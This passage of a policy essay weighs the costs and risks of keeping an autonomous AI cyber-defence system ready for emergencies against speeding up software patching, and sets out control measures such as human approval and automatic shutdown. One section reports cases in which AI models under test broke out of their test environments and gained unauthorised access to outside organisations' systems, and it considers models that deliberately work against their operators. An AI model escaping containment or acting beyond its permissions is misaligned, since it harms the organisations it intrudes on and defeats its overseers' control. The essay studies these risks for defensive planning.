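Project Glasswing suggests such tools can do a great deal. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that AI models had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in less than three weeks, according to Epoch AI's review. Epoch AI also judged that models were already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. If so, an owner may lose less than expected by holding back the most capable system.

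Bounded tools are also useful for attacks that never justify activating the standby capability. They are limited by the number of trained people available to review their results, and a very large attack could overwhelm the reviewers. This limit matters less if the tools have to fill a gap of three days than one of 60. Defenders can also use that time for measures that do not depend on any particular repair, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

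### Installing repairs faster

AI systems can now patch some software flaws in under an hour. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists' systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. They also found 18 real, unplanted flaws. According to CyberScoop, they patched 11 of the 12 in Java code but none of the six in C.

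The repairs were cheap as well. DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task, but that average also counts reports that only prove a flaw exists. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending as $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw patched. Even that figure overstates what one system would need, because seven teams worked on the same flaws.

Outside a competition, maintainers have to issue a patch and the organisations that use the software have to install it. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and some asked Anthropic to send fewer reports because they could not keep up. CyberScoop reports that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 in the 2026 edition of a yearly data breach study by Verizon, the telecommunications company. The study covered more than 13,000 organisations and flaws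 that attackers were known to be using. The organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before.

The 30 days in the invented budget are therefore less than organisations normally take, though they might hurry in an emergency. Part of the problem is volume, as the median organisation in Verizon's study faced about 50 percent more critical flaws than a year earlier, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, writes that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, supplied data for the study and has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells products for managing such flaws.

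Deadlines alone will not solve this. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the company will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90. Its reason is that other people's models increasingly find the same flaws, so secrecy protects users for less time. But Anthropic accepts that some flaws take longer to fix, particularly in critical infrastructure, where updates are hard to install. For example, a hospital may have to wait until a scanner is free before restarting the computer that controls it.

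Money for repair could help more. At its launch, Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in model usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits can also pay for writing patches, but people still have to review and release them. Governments could pay maintainers to be available in an emergency, and help hospitals buy spare machines so that one can be updated while another stays in use. Copies of important networks would let staff test patches before installing them, and a quick way to undo a bad patch would make it safer to install patches quickly.

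Based on the invented figures, preparing the AI system should probably come first, because it costs much less for each day saved. The chips, tests, connections, routine work and drills cost about $39 million a year and save 57 days, or about $0.7 million per day saved. If cutting installation from 30 days to 10 costs each of the 500 organisations $1 million a year, the total is $500 million, or $25 million per day saved. But preparing the AI system still leaves a 33-day response, which only faster repair can shorten much further. Faster repair also protects the organisations against ordinary attacks every week.

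If responding 57 days sooner would avoid $5 billion in damage, the $39 million is worth spending if the yearly chance of such an attack exceeds about 0.8 percent. If the real cost were ten times as high, the chance would have to exceed about 8 percent.

### Whether a warm system is already deployed

This preparation is a problem for a government that holds back autonomous AI because it might be dangerous. A system that runs every week, with trained operators and connections to hundreds of networks, may already carry most of the risks of a deployed system.

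Events in July 2026 show that even during testing, AI models can enter real systems their developers did not mean them to touch. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model under test reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

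Owners can reduce the risk by keeping most of the system in regular use with its autonomy switched off. In normal times, the same computers, software and operators could run tools with limited permissions, and a person would approve every change. The agents would act on their own only in drills, on copies of the networks, and each hospital would keep its connection switched off at its end. Activation would mean turning on the connections and widening the agents' permissions.

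This answer is reasonable but incomplete. The July incidents happened in test environments, so a drill on copied networks is safe only if the barriers around it hold, and those barriers need testing too. Operators would also get less practice supervising agents on live systems. An owner worried mainly about mistaken repairs may accept the remaining risk. An owner who thinks the model might deliberately work against its operators has a much stronger reason to keep it off, and may prefer a slower response.

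### Whether readiness makes use more likely

Officials who can activate a system in hours may use it for attacks that people with bounded tools could have handled. They may also keep extending an emergency, since there will usually be more flaws for the system to find. Clear limits would help, such as a threshold for activation, a requirement that two separate authorities agree, and automatic shutdown after 14 days unless both renew the activation.

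A government that refuses to prepare might still activate an untested system in a severe enough attack, much as the US Army bought an unproven process for making shells during a war. Suppose an unprepared government would do this once in 20 years, with a 10 percent chance of a serious accident each time, while a prepared one would activate its system once in four years, with a 1 percent chance each time. The yearly risk of a serious accident would be 0.5 percent without preparation and 0.25 percent with it, even though the prepared government used its system five times as often. If the prepared government activated its system every year, its yearly risk would rise to 1 percent, twice the risk without preparation.

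The result depends on how much preparation improves safety and how well the rules limit use, and nobody has good estimates of either. Drills could provide some evidence about both. They would show how often the system makes serious mistakes, and a few could describe attacks just short of the threshold to see whether officials leave the system off.
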